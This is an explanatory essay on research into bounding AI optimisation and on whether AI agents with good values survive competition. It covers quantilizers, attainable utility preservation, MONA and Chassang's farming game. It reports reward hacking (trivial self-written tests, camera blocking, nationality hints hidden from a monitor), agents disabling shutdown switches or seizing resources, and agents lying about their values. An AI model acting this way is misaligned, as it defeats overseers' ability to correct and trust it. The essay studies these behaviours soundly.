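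A *satisficer* accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold, instead of maximising. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong describes one that values every paperclip equally and has a threshold of 9. It reaches that threshold once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, so it doesn't go on counting them.

But such an agent may also be content to turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser's decisions are at least as good in expectation, so if the agent can easily rewrite itself, becoming one may be the simplest way to reach its threshold. One of Armstrong's readers gave an example where it is the only way. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, which she can turn down to get 10.

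- As a satisficer she will accept the 9, so she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold.
- As a maximiser she would hold out for the 10, so she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which meets it.

Sally therefore rewrites herself before the toss. Another reader pointed out that a satisficer that cannot edit its own code could build a maximiser instead.

A satisficer whose current plan meets the threshold doesn't need to do any of this, but it has no reason not to. With a threshold of 5 in the switch example, leaving the switch alone (5) and disabling it (9) are both acceptable, and the agent's choice may depend on which it considers first. Designers would have to add a rule for choosing among acceptable plans, and the agent's safety would then depend mostly on that rule.

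### A penalty on side effects

One such rule penalizes the agent for changing how much it can do. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) presents Alexander Turner's method for this, *attainable utility preservation*. His thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), treats specifying a reward as a repeated process in which designers correct their mistakes. Correcting the reward does not help if the agent has already made the right goal unreachable. The agent should therefore pursue its present reward while keeping its ability to pursue others.

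*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives the formula as

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)|

*R*_AUP(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *s* is the agent's situation, *a* the action it is considering and *a*₀ a baseline action, such as doing nothing.
- *Q*ᵢ is how well the agent could do at the *i*th of several auxiliary goals after taking that action. Nobody needs the agent to pursue these goals. They serve only to measure its abilities.
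- *R* is the reward for the agent's real task, and *R*_AUP the reward after the penalty.
- *λ* sets how heavily the penalty counts, and the scale is usually the total the agent could attain at the auxiliary goals after the baseline action.

The vertical bars make the penalty apply to gains in ability as well as losses. If it applied only to losses, it might stop an agent from wrecking a data centre but not from taking one over.

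Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and an agent that does nothing could achieve 4 on one and 6 on the other, so the scale is 10. Ordinary work earns a reward of 5 and changes those two values by 0.7 in total. Taking over a data centre would earn 8 but raise each value by 10, a total change of 20. If *λ* is 2, ordinary work scores 5 − 2 × 0.07 = 4.86 and the takeover scores 8 − 2 × 2 = 4, so the agent does the ordinary work. If *λ* is 1, the scores are 4.93 and 6, so the agent takes over the data centre.

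The same penalty applies if the agent disables its shutdown switch, because doing so increases what it can expect to achieve on nearly every auxiliary goal.

Turner's thesis reports that agents in small simulated environments earned their main reward while avoiding side effects that nobody had listed, even when their auxiliary goals were drawn at random. Choosing *λ* is harder outside a simulation. *Calibrating Conservatism* adjusts it during operation, using statistical methods that guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This guarantee suits mistakes people can recover from, but it is less reassuring if the first failure could be a catastrophe. The penalty measures only what the agent itself could do, so it might miss power that the agent hands to another system.

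### Limited optimisation

Jessica Taylor proposed limiting how hard an agent searches for the best plan. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, announced the idea in *New paper* (2015), using the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market. If its utility function counts only money, the agent ignores whether it causes a crash.

Taylor's alternative to a maximiser is a *quantilizer*. It starts from a *base distribution*, a set of probabilities over actions that is usually based on what people do. It ranks the actions by utility, then picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to their base probabilities. Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that with *q* at 0.1, it picks from the best 10%. With *q* at 1 it imitates people, and as *q* approaches zero it comes to choose the best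 action people might take.

Because the quantilizer spreads its choices over a fraction *q* of the base distribution, it cannot choose any action more than 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution does. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under the base distribution

Suppose one human plan in a thousand causes a disaster with a harm of 1, so a randomly chosen human plan has an expected harm of 0.001. With *q* at 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous plan ranks in the top 1%. The limit holds even if nobody knows in advance which plans are disastrous.

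Quantilizing is a good defence against extreme ways of gathering resources. If one plan in a billion involves seizing control of the stock exchange, the quantilizer chooses such a plan at most once in ten million times, whereas a maximiser chooses it every time if it ranks first.

The guarantee depends on the base distribution. Carey requires the demonstrations to adequately represent whatever the designer leaves out of the utility function. He also shows that the guarantee fails if the omitted effects have no limit in either direction, good or bad. Large hidden benefits in the ordinary plans might then cancel, on average, the large hidden costs of the top-ranked ones. The average would look safe, but the quantilizer would choose from the top-ranked plans. Pure imitation keeps its guarantee in that case.

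A quantilizer also cannot safely do much better than people. To find a plan that a person would think of once in a million attempts, it needs a *q* of about one in a million. With a base cost of 0.001, the bound on expected cost is 1,000, which gives no protection against a disaster with a cost of 1.

Repeated use weakens the bound further. Ten decisions with a bound of 0.1 each have a combined bound of 1. The problem is worse when harm requires several actions together. Suppose a disaster takes two actions, and people choose each independently once in a thousand times, so both occur once in a million. A quantilizer that makes the two choices separately, with *q* at 0.01, might take each action a tenth of the time and both a hundredth of the time. Its risk is then 10,000 times the human risk instead of 100 times. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method from repeated games,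 where it assumes independent costs, to decisions that affect later situations, and gives an efficient algorithm for computing what to do.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed score. In a pinball game, for example, an agent could accumulate points by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table. Agents trained to maximise the flawed scores exploited them in all three tasks, and the quantilizers scored better on the true measure. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation at making a one-legged robot hop. But quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car out of a valley and at pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee.

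### A short horizon

An agent that acquires resources, such as computing power, usually benefits later, when it uses them, so an agent that ignores later rewards has little reason to acquire them. *Myopic training* is meant to produce such agents by rewarding each action only for its immediate results.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a form of bounded objective at Google DeepMind called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for any later reward it makes possible. Under MONA, an action gets credit only for the reward at that step. An overseer adds approval for actions that look useful for later steps, so the agent can still carry out long tasks. The overseer must base this approval on its own prediction, not on what actually happens.

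Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the agent's incentive to control later situations and rewards, though the agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval. The agent might also gather resources if the overseer thought that was a good idea. But training no longer rewards it for schemes whose value the overseer cannot see.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, giving both kinds of agent the same rewards in each comparison. In the task most similar to the off-switch problem, an agent on a small grid earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. The run ended once a camera detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box, keep the run going and score twice. The researchers also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. Agents with longer horizons blocked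 the camera more often, and agents with a one-step horizon did not learn to block it.

In the second task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less measured reward but did better on tests it had not written.

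The third task used invented loan applications. The agent had to summarise each application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. In the data, cash flow indicated the right answer 70% of the time and nationality always did. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent scored well above that by hinting at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and a monitor failed to detect the hints. The MONA agent scored about 0.4.

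The experiments are small, and none measures resource gathering directly. When the researchers based approval on how a frozen model completed the loan task, the method failed and the agent went back to conveying nationality. MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, and it cannot rule out long-term aims from other parts of a system's training.

### What a limit costs in competition

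All four methods reduce what an agent gains from power, and most of them also reduce what it can do for its owner. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA will earn less reward than ordinary training "almost by definition". They doubt it could have found AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, because human experts at first took that move for a blunder. MONA would lose nothing if the overseer's approval were perfect, but such an overseer would already know how to do the task. They do not recommend MONA for today's systems and prefer more monitoring instead.

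The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will gradually remove such limits. A *tool AI* gives people information or advice and leaves them to act, as Google Maps suggests a route but does not drive. An *agent AI* acts on its own. Gwern gives two reasons to expect agent AIs to outcompete tool AIs.

Owners of AI systems have an economic incentive to remove human reviewers. If human review takes half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the whole process. The incentive therefore grows as the AI gets faster. Gwern points to "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. The human partners at first chose most of the moves, but from about 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided games.

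The other concerns intelligence. A system learns more if it can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how much computation to use on a question. An agent can also do anything a tool can, because it can decline to act. With enough experience to know when to decline, it should therefore never do worse than a tool.

*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion by reasoning that if somebody asks a tool for the best plan, that plan may be to put the tool in charge.

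Gwern's second argument extends to every limit in this section, because an unlimited system can choose any plan that a limited one can. But the argument shows only that the unlimited system does at least as well by the score it maximises. In the programming experiment, the unlimited system scored higher but wrote worse code, so a customer would prefer the MONA agent after running the code, but the unlimited system if they looked only at the score. The loan experiment is less encouraging, because the forbidden information did predict the recorded answers, and a lender that cared only about those answers would lose accuracy by using MONA. Whether selection works against limited systems therefore depends on what buyers want and what they can check.

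Most of these limits are also easy for developers to relax a little at a time, even if the agent has no desire to escape them. Suppose developers using the quantilizer above cut *q* by a tenth with each new release because each cut slightly improves results. The bound on expected cost rises only from 0.1 to 0.11 after one release, but after 22 releases it exceeds 1 and no longer limits the probability of a disaster with a cost of 1. Developers could raise a satisficer's target, lower *λ* or lengthen a training horizon in the same gradual way.

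Something similar can happen during training. Farquhar and colleagues compare training an AI against a weak monitor to breeding antibiotic-resistant bacteria. The training removes the bad behaviour that the monitor detects and leaves the rest. Unlike a better monitor, a short horizon removes the reward for elaborate cheating even when nobody detects the cheating.

### The market for bounded services

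Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expects advanced AI to be a large collection of services, and rejects the assumption that it must be a single agent with goals of its own. Shah (2019), summarising the report, describes these services as systems optimised for specific, bounded tasks such as translation or medical diagnosis. AI research would be another of these automated tasks, so progress could be very fast without an agent in charge. Drexler regards agents as one kind of product "rather than a natural or necessary engine of progress in themselves" (quoted in *Comprehensive AI Services*, EA Forum).

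Drexler's answer to Gwern's argument about intelligence is reasonable. Choosing data or designing an experiment is an action, but it can also be a bounded task with a budget and a deadline, and a system can do it well without having further aims. His answer to the economic argument is weaker. Bounded services suit a company that knows which tasks it wants done, but they work much less well for the many owners who want money made with as little supervision as possible.

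Four years after the report, Drexler wrote in *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that his model fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed in ways he had not anticipated. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, counters that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Both can be right, because a company can sell an agent as a service and still give it a narrow task, a spending limit and an end date.

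Some buyers will pay for such limits. Gwern accepts that regulation and fears of rare disasters or of many systems failing at once could slow or even stop the adoption of agents. He also cites the trading firm Knight Capital, where losses mounted before people could work out what had gone wrong and intervene. A firm that has to pay for an accident like that has a reason to accept a slower system.

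An owner's reason to choose a bounded system depends on how much of the cost of an accident the owner would pay. Suppose a bounded system earns its owner 100 a year and an unbounded one earns 110, but the unbounded one may cause an accident that costs 1,000. If the owner pays the whole cost, the bounded system is the better choice whenever the yearly chance of an accident is above 1%. If the owner pays only a fifth and other people pay the rest, the chance has to be above 5%. When the chance is between 1% and 5%, well-informed buyers who pay only a fifth will choose the unbounded system, even though its expected accident cost is greater than the extra 10 it earns. Developers racing one another may not take the time to estimate the chance.

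## Whether agents with good values survive competition

Designers could also give an agent good values without limiting its power, so that it uses whatever it gains for people's benefit. Such an agent may still protect itself and gather resources, but people would have less reason to fear it. If developers can instil the right values to begin with, this remedy addresses the danger from agents that reason that survival and resources serve their goals.

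Competition could still remove those values. Helping people takes money, time and computing power that a rival could put into its own growth. The *cost of alignment* is the share of growth or performance that a system gives up by serving people. In his talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether good values can compete with values devoted entirely to expansion.

### Copying the winning strategy

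Game theory offers one reason to think that agents with good values can survive competition. In a game such as noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts, so the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins. If such a strategy existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use it too.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) applies this idea to influence over the long-run future. Suppose AI systems with bad values control 1% of the world's resources, and people, with AI systems that serve them, control the other 99%. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the bad AI systems, and each group could copy those systems' strategy. By symmetry, each group should expect to end up with as much influence as the bad AI systems, so people should expect to have 99% of the influence in total.

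People do not yet know in detail what they will want in the distant future, so their influence has to be flexible. Their AI systems would gather money, computing power and security now, and people would decide later how to use these resources. On this view, instrumental convergence is a reason for optimism, because if the same means are useful for nearly every goal, an AI with bad goals has no special advantage in acquiring them.

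Christiano gives several ways the assumption could fail, some of them in discussion with readers:

- People may not know how to make a very capable AI serve them. An AI with bad values would then have abilities that people cannot safely use.
- People are fragile. An AI could threaten to kill them, and they may have no equally serious threat to make in return.
- Some people do not understand or care about the distant future, and may spend their influence while others invest.
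- Some may hand their resources to an AI with bad values because it seems like a good idea at the time.

Christiano regards a lack of concern for the distant future as a one-time loss. If people immediately spend a tenth of their resources on other things, their share of what remains falls only from 99% to about 98.9%. A recurring loss, like the 5% handicap in the earlier example, is much more serious because it keeps reducing people's share.

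One of Christiano's readers argued that corrigibility conflicts with competing well, because an AI that defers to its users repeats their mistakes and cannot copy a strategy too subtle for them to approve. Christiano replied that users could ask for something broad, such as making money while keeping them in control of it, and that the AI should follow what they would want on reflection. The reader answered that such an AI might ignore a real attempt to switch it off if it believed that the user, on reflection, would want it to keep running. The more freedom an AI needs to match its rivals, the more its users have to trust its judgement of what they want.

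### Obedient systems in a race

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how competition could harm people even if no single AI or person is to blame. In one story, companies buy software that advises managers and then let it do the managing. Companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated ones trade mainly with each other, until they can run without human input. Because they sell people plenty of cheap goods, nobody can show in court that they are doing harm. By the time people agree that the companies are dangerous, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

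Critch then changes the details, but the ending is the same each time. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and grow faster, so the strict countries relax their rules or lose importance. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and someone who gets distracted will catch up, but the group still arrives. It may even be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one person out of it.

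An AI chief executive could obey its board through much of this scenario. At first the board meets with it regularly to correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead because rival companies are doing the same. Every board would prefer that all the companies stop, but any company that stopped alone would fall behind its rivals.

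Critch also warns against treating almost perfect alignment as perfect. If each decision preserves 99.99% of what people care about, and the losses multiply, about 37% is left after 10,000 decisions and practically nothing after a million. The calculation assumes that nobody corrects the errors, and the boards gave up the meetings that were meant for correcting them.

Christiano and others objected that an AI that keeps its board satisfied while drifting away from what the board really wants is misaligned. They argued that a well-aligned AI would tell shareholders and governments that they were heading for extinction, and that the few governments with the power to stop the race would have strong reason to do so. They also argued that keeping people alive and well would take a tiny share of a very large economy. Critch accepted this for the long run, but thought that ignoring human values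 could give a much larger advantage early in the race.

The objection is convincing about the end of the story, since a company that lets its shareholders suffocate is not serving them, but less so about the boards' decision to stop the meetings, which could happen without any fault in the AI. How far things then drift depends on how much serving people slows growth. If it slows growth by 0.1% per generation instead of 5%, agents that serve people take about 4,600 generations to shrink from a 99% majority to half, which leaves much more time to intervene. Critch wants both to build AI systems that care strongly about people's survival and to weaken competitive pressure.

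### Machines that make machines

Markets might penalise AI systems that put their own growth first, because customers want useful goods. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, test this idea with an economic model. Each firm buys a machine and decides how much electricity to give it. The machine's software directs it to make up to *h* new machines, then use any remaining capacity to make goods for people. Every new machine gets a copy of the same software. Each machine needs one replacement, so people get the most goods when *h* is 1.

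Suppose each machine gets enough electricity to produce 3 units. The efficient type makes 1 machine and 2 units of goods. A copying error creates a type with *h* at 1.1, which makes 1.1 machines on average and 1.9 units of goods. If buyers cannot tell the two apart, they pay the same for both and give both the same electricity. The faulty type then becomes about ten times as common in 24 generations.

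If buyers can read the software perfectly, prices can prevent this. Buyers pay little or nothing for machines of the faulty type, so a firm that owns such a machine earns less from the copies the machine makes. The firm gives the machine less electricity, and the machine can no longer make more than one copy of itself. The efficient outcome can therefore be stable.

Most of the paper concerns buyers who see only a noisy record of what a machine has produced. Ely and Szentes prove that even a very accurate record is not enough to keep faulty machines from spreading. A faulty machine gains from making extra copies and loses from lower market prices, but as the fault gets smaller, the loss shrinks much faster than the gain. For example, suppose a machine with *h* = 1 + *δ* gains *δ* from its extra copies and loses 10*δ*² from lower prices. A machine with *δ* = 0.2 gains 0.2 and loses 0.4, so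 it dies out, but one with *δ* = 0.01 gains 0.01 and loses only 0.001, so it spreads. More accurate records might raise the loss to 1,000*δ*², but any fault smaller than 0.001 would still spread. The model's only stable outcome is one where machines make only machines and people get no goods.

In this model, an efficient machine cannot protect its values by copying the winning strategy, because that strategy is to give people less. A more flexible machine might give people as little as its rival does for a while and then give them more later, but the model represents software as a fixed number, so its machines cannot change strategy in this way.

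Accurate records still slow the spread of faults, since a fault of 0.001 takes about 2,300 generations to become ten times as common. People in the model cannot repair the software, ban a type of machine or make every new copy from a tested original. The model therefore shows that prices alone are not a sufficient safeguard, but it does not show that people would let their consumption fall to zero without trying other remedies.

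### The farming game

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, removes human control altogether and asks whether AI agents could keep each other in line. In his game, half the agents grow barley and half grow hops. Each round has three stages:

1. *Planting*: each farm chooses a seed, which determines how much it grows.
2. *Trading*: each barley farm meets a hops farm. They make beer only if both agree to trade, and each can see the other's *constitution*, the written principles that guide its choices.
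3. *Expansion*: each farm decides how much of its beer to give to people, and invests the rest in growth. Some farms die each round, and the more a farm invests, the better its chance of taking over the vacant ones, which then follow its constitution.

In the mathematical version every farm grows the same amount, so a type's fitness is

fitness = (1 − *s*) × *m*

where *s* is the share of beer it gives to people and *m* the chance that its trade goes through. A simple altruist that gives half its beer and trades with everyone has a fitness of ½. A selfish farm that gives nothing has a fitness of 1 as long as others will trade with it. If every farm were replaced each round, selfish farms that began as 1% of the population would be in the majority after seven rounds.

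Farms can defend their values by refusing to trade. A *first-order enforcer* gives beer to people and trades only with farms that also do so. A lone selfish farm among first-order enforcers has no trading partners. But a simple altruist, which gives beer to people and trades with anyone, does just as well as the enforcers because they still trade with it. Simple altruists can therefore become common, and once they are, selfish farms can trade with them. Farms could add a second rule against trading with anyone who does not enforce the first, but then nobody enforces the second. Chassang proves that any finite chain of such rules can break down in this way, starting with the last rule.

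A *recursive enforcer* closes this gap by trading only with partners whose rules are at least as strict as its own, including this rule about partners. If 99% of farms are recursive enforcers that give away half their beer, each has a fitness of ½ × 0.99 = 0.495. The selfish 1% can trade only with each other, so their fitness is 0.01 and they die out.

### Why rare invaders fail but continuing mutation succeeds

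Recursive enforcement protects a population only while enforcers are common enough. If *u* is the share of farms that are selfish, selfish farms have a fitness of *u* and enforcers have a fitness of (1 − *s*)(1 − *u*). When *s* is ½, enforcers have the advantage only if they make up more than two-thirds of the population.

In an infinite population with a single small invasion, selfish farms never reach a third. In a finite population where mutations keep occurring, they sometimes get there by luck. For a population of *N* farms in which one farm is replaced at a time, Chassang calculates the chance that a single mutant's descendants eventually take over:

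- one selfish farm among enforcers: 1/(2 − *s*)ᴺ⁻¹
- one enforcer among selfish farms: ((1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*))ᴺ⁻¹

With ten farms and *s* at ½, a selfish mutant takes over about once in 38 attempts, and an enforcer once in 19,683. A new enforcer does badly because it refuses to trade with nearly everyone and gives away half of the little beer it makes. If mutations in both directions are equally likely and very rare, the population consists of enforcers only about 0.2% of the time, and even less in larger populations.

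These figures describe the very long run. With 100 farms, a lone selfish mutant would succeed about once in 270 quadrillion attempts, so a large population of enforcers could last practically forever if mutations were rare enough. Recursive enforcement is much less secure when many farms change their values at once.

Chassang's remedy is the *pragmatic enforcer*, which acts according to how common its type is. In one of his numerical examples it follows these rules:

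- Below 50% of the population, it trades with everyone and gives people nothing.
- From 50% to 85%, it trades only with its own type and still gives people nothing.
- Above 85%, it also starts giving beer to people, rising to half its beer at 95%.

When pragmatic farms make up 40% of the population, they and selfish farms both have a fitness of 1. Recursive enforcers at the same share would have 0.2, against 0.6 for selfish farms. At 70%, pragmatic farms have 0.7 and selfish farms 0.3. At 95%, pragmatic farms give away half their beer and have 0.475, against 0.05 for selfish farms. Pragmatic farms are never at a disadvantage, because they give away beer only when their majority is large enough to make up for the loss. Chassang proves that if they wait for a large enough majority before sharing, and mutations are very rare, a population of pragmatic and selfish farms is entirely pragmatic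 at least half the time.

This is close to Christiano's idea of gathering influence first and using it for people later. But people get nothing until the good agents hold a large majority. That may be acceptable if people have savings to live on, but not if they depend on the beer.

### Language models on the farm

Chassang also ran the game with AI agents. Each simulation had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, and OpenAI's gpt-6-luna made every decision. All the farms in a simulation started with the same constitution, which told them to give people at least 50% of their beer and to avoid rotten seeds. The enforcers had extra principles about whom to trade with. Forty farms were replaced each round.

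The constitution was also each farm's only memory, so farms used it to record which seeds grew well. The language model revised the constitution after every round. Before each revision, there was a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one principle from scratch, using only that round's events. A constitution could hold ten principles of up to 50 words each.

The pragmatic constitution was looser than the theory. It told farms to give 50% of their beer if their partner was committed to sharing and 30% otherwise. Farms applied all their trading restrictions if people had received more than 40% of the beer in the previous round. Otherwise, they required only that a partner give something.

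The averages over ten simulations for each constitution were:

| Starting constitution | Beer produced | Beer given to people | Share given to people | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple altruist | 17,016 | 2,371 | 13.9% | 99.1% |
| First-order enforcer | 15,787 | 3,412 | 21.6% | 91.8% |
| Recursive enforcer | 13,034 | 3,472 | 26.7% | 76.3% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 13,162 | 4,334 | 33.0% | 76.5% |

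Recursive enforcers gave people a larger share than first-order enforcers did, but they refused so many trades that people received about the same amount of beer. Pragmatic enforcers refused just as many trades and still gave people about a quarter more beer. Chassang attributes this to their being selective when it did not hurt their own growth. The evidence for this advantage is moderate, with *p*-values of about 5%.

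The original promise to share at least half did not last under any of the four constitutions. Sharing declined under all of them, and in the last twenty rounds averaged about 6% for the first three. Farms rarely became purely selfish at once. Their commitments to people weakened, became conditional, or were replaced by notes about seeds and growth. Many farms still refused trades at the end, after most of the sharing had stopped, so the population kept losing trades to enforcement that no longer did people much good.

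Simulations with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, produced the same ranking. Simple altruists gave people 2,377 units of beer, and pragmatic enforcers gave them 4,741. Pragmatic enforcers also gave people the most in two single runs with gpt-5-mini, though in one of them recursive enforcers gave less than first-order enforcers.

Selection probably accounts for only part of the decline. Each round, there is a 25% chance that one of ten possible principles is rewritten, so any particular principle has a 2.5% chance of being overwritten. Unless something restores it, half of all lineages would lose it within about 27 rounds and 92% within 100, even if every farm were equally fit. Chassang chose high rates of death and mutation to make the simulations cheaper. The differences between constitutions are better evidence that enforcement helps, because all of them faced the same rate of rewriting. But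 those differences might also arise because the enforcers' constitutions mention sharing in several principles, so overwriting one leaves the others in place.

### When the farmers can lie

Enforcement in these simulations works because farms can read each other's constitutions. Chassang considers this the most important of his strong assumptions. Anthropic publishes a detailed constitution for its Claude models, but checking that it guides every decision is harder, and a full check might expose trade secrets. Agents could instead respond to each other's past choices, which are harder to fake than a written promise.

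Chassang's agents follow inherited principles and do not plan around their partners' rules. An agent that reasons could write a generous constitution but keep all its beer. Suppose honest farms give away a share *s* of their beer, and partners detect and refuse a liar with probability *d*. While liars are rare, their fitness is 1 − *d* and that of honest farms is 1 − *s*, so honesty wins only if *d* is greater than *s*. If honest farms give away half their beer, partners must catch a liar more than half the time. If they give away 5%, partners must catch a liar more than 5% of the time. So the less agents give up by having good values, the less often partners must catch liars for those values to win.

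Small lies are harder to catch. A farm that promises 50% and gives 48% can invest 52 units for every 50 that an honest farm invests, and partners would have to refuse about 4% of its trades to cancel the advantage. Refusing to trade is a harsher penalty than the lower prices in Ely and Szentes's model, so the farms may do better than that market. But if the evidence is noisy, strict farms will also refuse honest partners by mistake. Refused trades can waste a lot of beer, as the recursive enforcers showed.

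Reasoning could also make selfish agents behave better. If most farms are enforcers and can check what others do, a selfish farm has a reason to share to keep trading. People would get their beer even from farms that did not care about them. But such farms would stop sharing once enforcement weakened, and they might try to weaken it. They could exploit the pragmatic constitution by making average sharing look lower than 40%, since pragmatic farms would then drop most of their restrictions.

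Chassang suggests training agents to recognise misbehaviour in other agents, keep the evidence and report it to people. This would give people many more observers than a central monitor could. It might also limit the spread of bad ideas between agents that are not copies of each other. Chassang thinks this kind of spread occurred when OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

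### Agents that rewrite their own goals

An agent that cannot fool its partners about its values might gain by actually changing them. This conflicts with Omohundro's claim that agents protect their utility functions, though he allowed for exceptions. For example, an agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and let its opponents see the change, to deter them from attacking.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, expand on this exception. The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Miller and colleagues argue that this can fail in competitive surroundings, where clever agents have reasons to change their goals. They expect an agent to do so mainly when three conditions hold:

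1. It expects the change to produce better results by the standard of its present goals.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

They illustrate this with a promise. An AI offers Alice a reward for cooperating. Suppose her cooperation adds 10 to the AI's utility and giving the reward subtracts 2. Once Alice has cooperated, the AI does better by keeping the reward, with 10 instead of 8. Alice foresees this and refuses, so the AI gets 0. Now suppose the AI visibly changes its utility function so that breaking a promise subtracts 3. Cheating then yields 7 and giving the reward yields 8, so Alice can trust the AI, which gets 8 instead of 0 even by its old utility function. A good reputation can sometimes earn the same trust, but not when the gain from one betrayal is large enough.

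The same pressure could improve an agent with bad values. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser that fears its programmers will turn it off. It changes its utility function to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, later adds the flourishing of humanity, and makes its code easier to read so that people will believe it. When it becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

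The paperclip maximiser becomes kinder because people can still switch it off. If other AI systems are the main threat, an agent has more reason to please those systems. Miller and colleagues expect that in extreme competition, where doing slightly worse than others can be fatal, agents will give up almost all of their original goals and all end up with nearly the same goals, ones suited to survival. Selection leads to a similar population, but here the agents choose the changes themselves.

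An agent with good values can still have reason to weaken them in order to survive. Suppose an agent that devotes all its resources to people has a 50% chance of surviving the next round of competition, but would have an 80% chance if it changed its values to devote only 90% to them. The change would raise the expected share of its resources going to people from 50% to 72%, which is an improvement by its present values. The agent would then judge the next change by its new values, which give people slightly less weight. An agent that foresaw the whole series of changes might refuse the first one, but only if it could survive without it.

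An agent far more powerful than all the others would not face this choice. Miller and colleagues expect it to keep its original goals, good or bad, because it doesn't need to worry about how anyone else treats it.

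## A single highest authority

Another remedy is to end the competition, since an agent can keep its values more easily if it has no rivals. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency must be able to prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

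A singleton could be a democratic world government, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could stop. It could even be a moral code that required people to favour others who follow it, if they could check who did. Once enough people followed the code, the rest would have a selfish reason to follow it too, much as selfish farms have a reason to share among Chassang's enforcers.

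A singleton could let people pursue their own goals under common laws, as a liberal democracy does. If a machine were in charge, it might enforce so few rules that people hardly noticed it. All singletons can solve problems that require the whole world to coordinate, and Bostrom thinks harmful evolution may be one of those problems.

### How competition could remove what people value

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) questions the belief that evolution will keep leading somewhere good because it has already produced minds and civilisation. That success may have been luck. Even if life died out on 99.9% of planets before anyone could wonder about its prospects, everyone who did wonder would live on one of the remaining planets and see a long record of success.

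He then describes two ways life could become more complex and productive while losing what people care about. Both involve *uploads*, software copies of human brains.

In the first scenario, uploads pay specialised programs to do parts of their thinking. An upload might rent an arithmetic module for its accounts, then a language module, and finally an executive module to make its decisions. An upload that still did all its own thinking might enjoy the work, but it would be less efficient and would be outcompeted. The result could be a very rich society in which nobody is conscious, so nobody benefits from the wealth.

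In the second, the workers are still conscious but do nothing except dull, repetitive work. Humour, love, games and art disappear because agents that spend time on them fall behind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a milder danger, in which people gradually hand over government, culture and the economy to more competent AI systems. Competition might cause this whether or not it benefits people.

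People have leisure today partly because they don't try to have as many descendants as possible. A man with that aim would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and few men do. Human reproduction is also slow, so economies have been able to grow faster than populations. Software can copy itself almost instantly, and Bostrom thinks a population of uploads might double within days.

Suppose the number of uploads doubles every week while the economy doubles every year. After ten weeks, 1,024 times as many uploads share an economy that is 14% larger, and average income has fallen by 99.9%. When income barely covers survival, an agent that spends some of it on art may not be able to afford the computing power it runs on.

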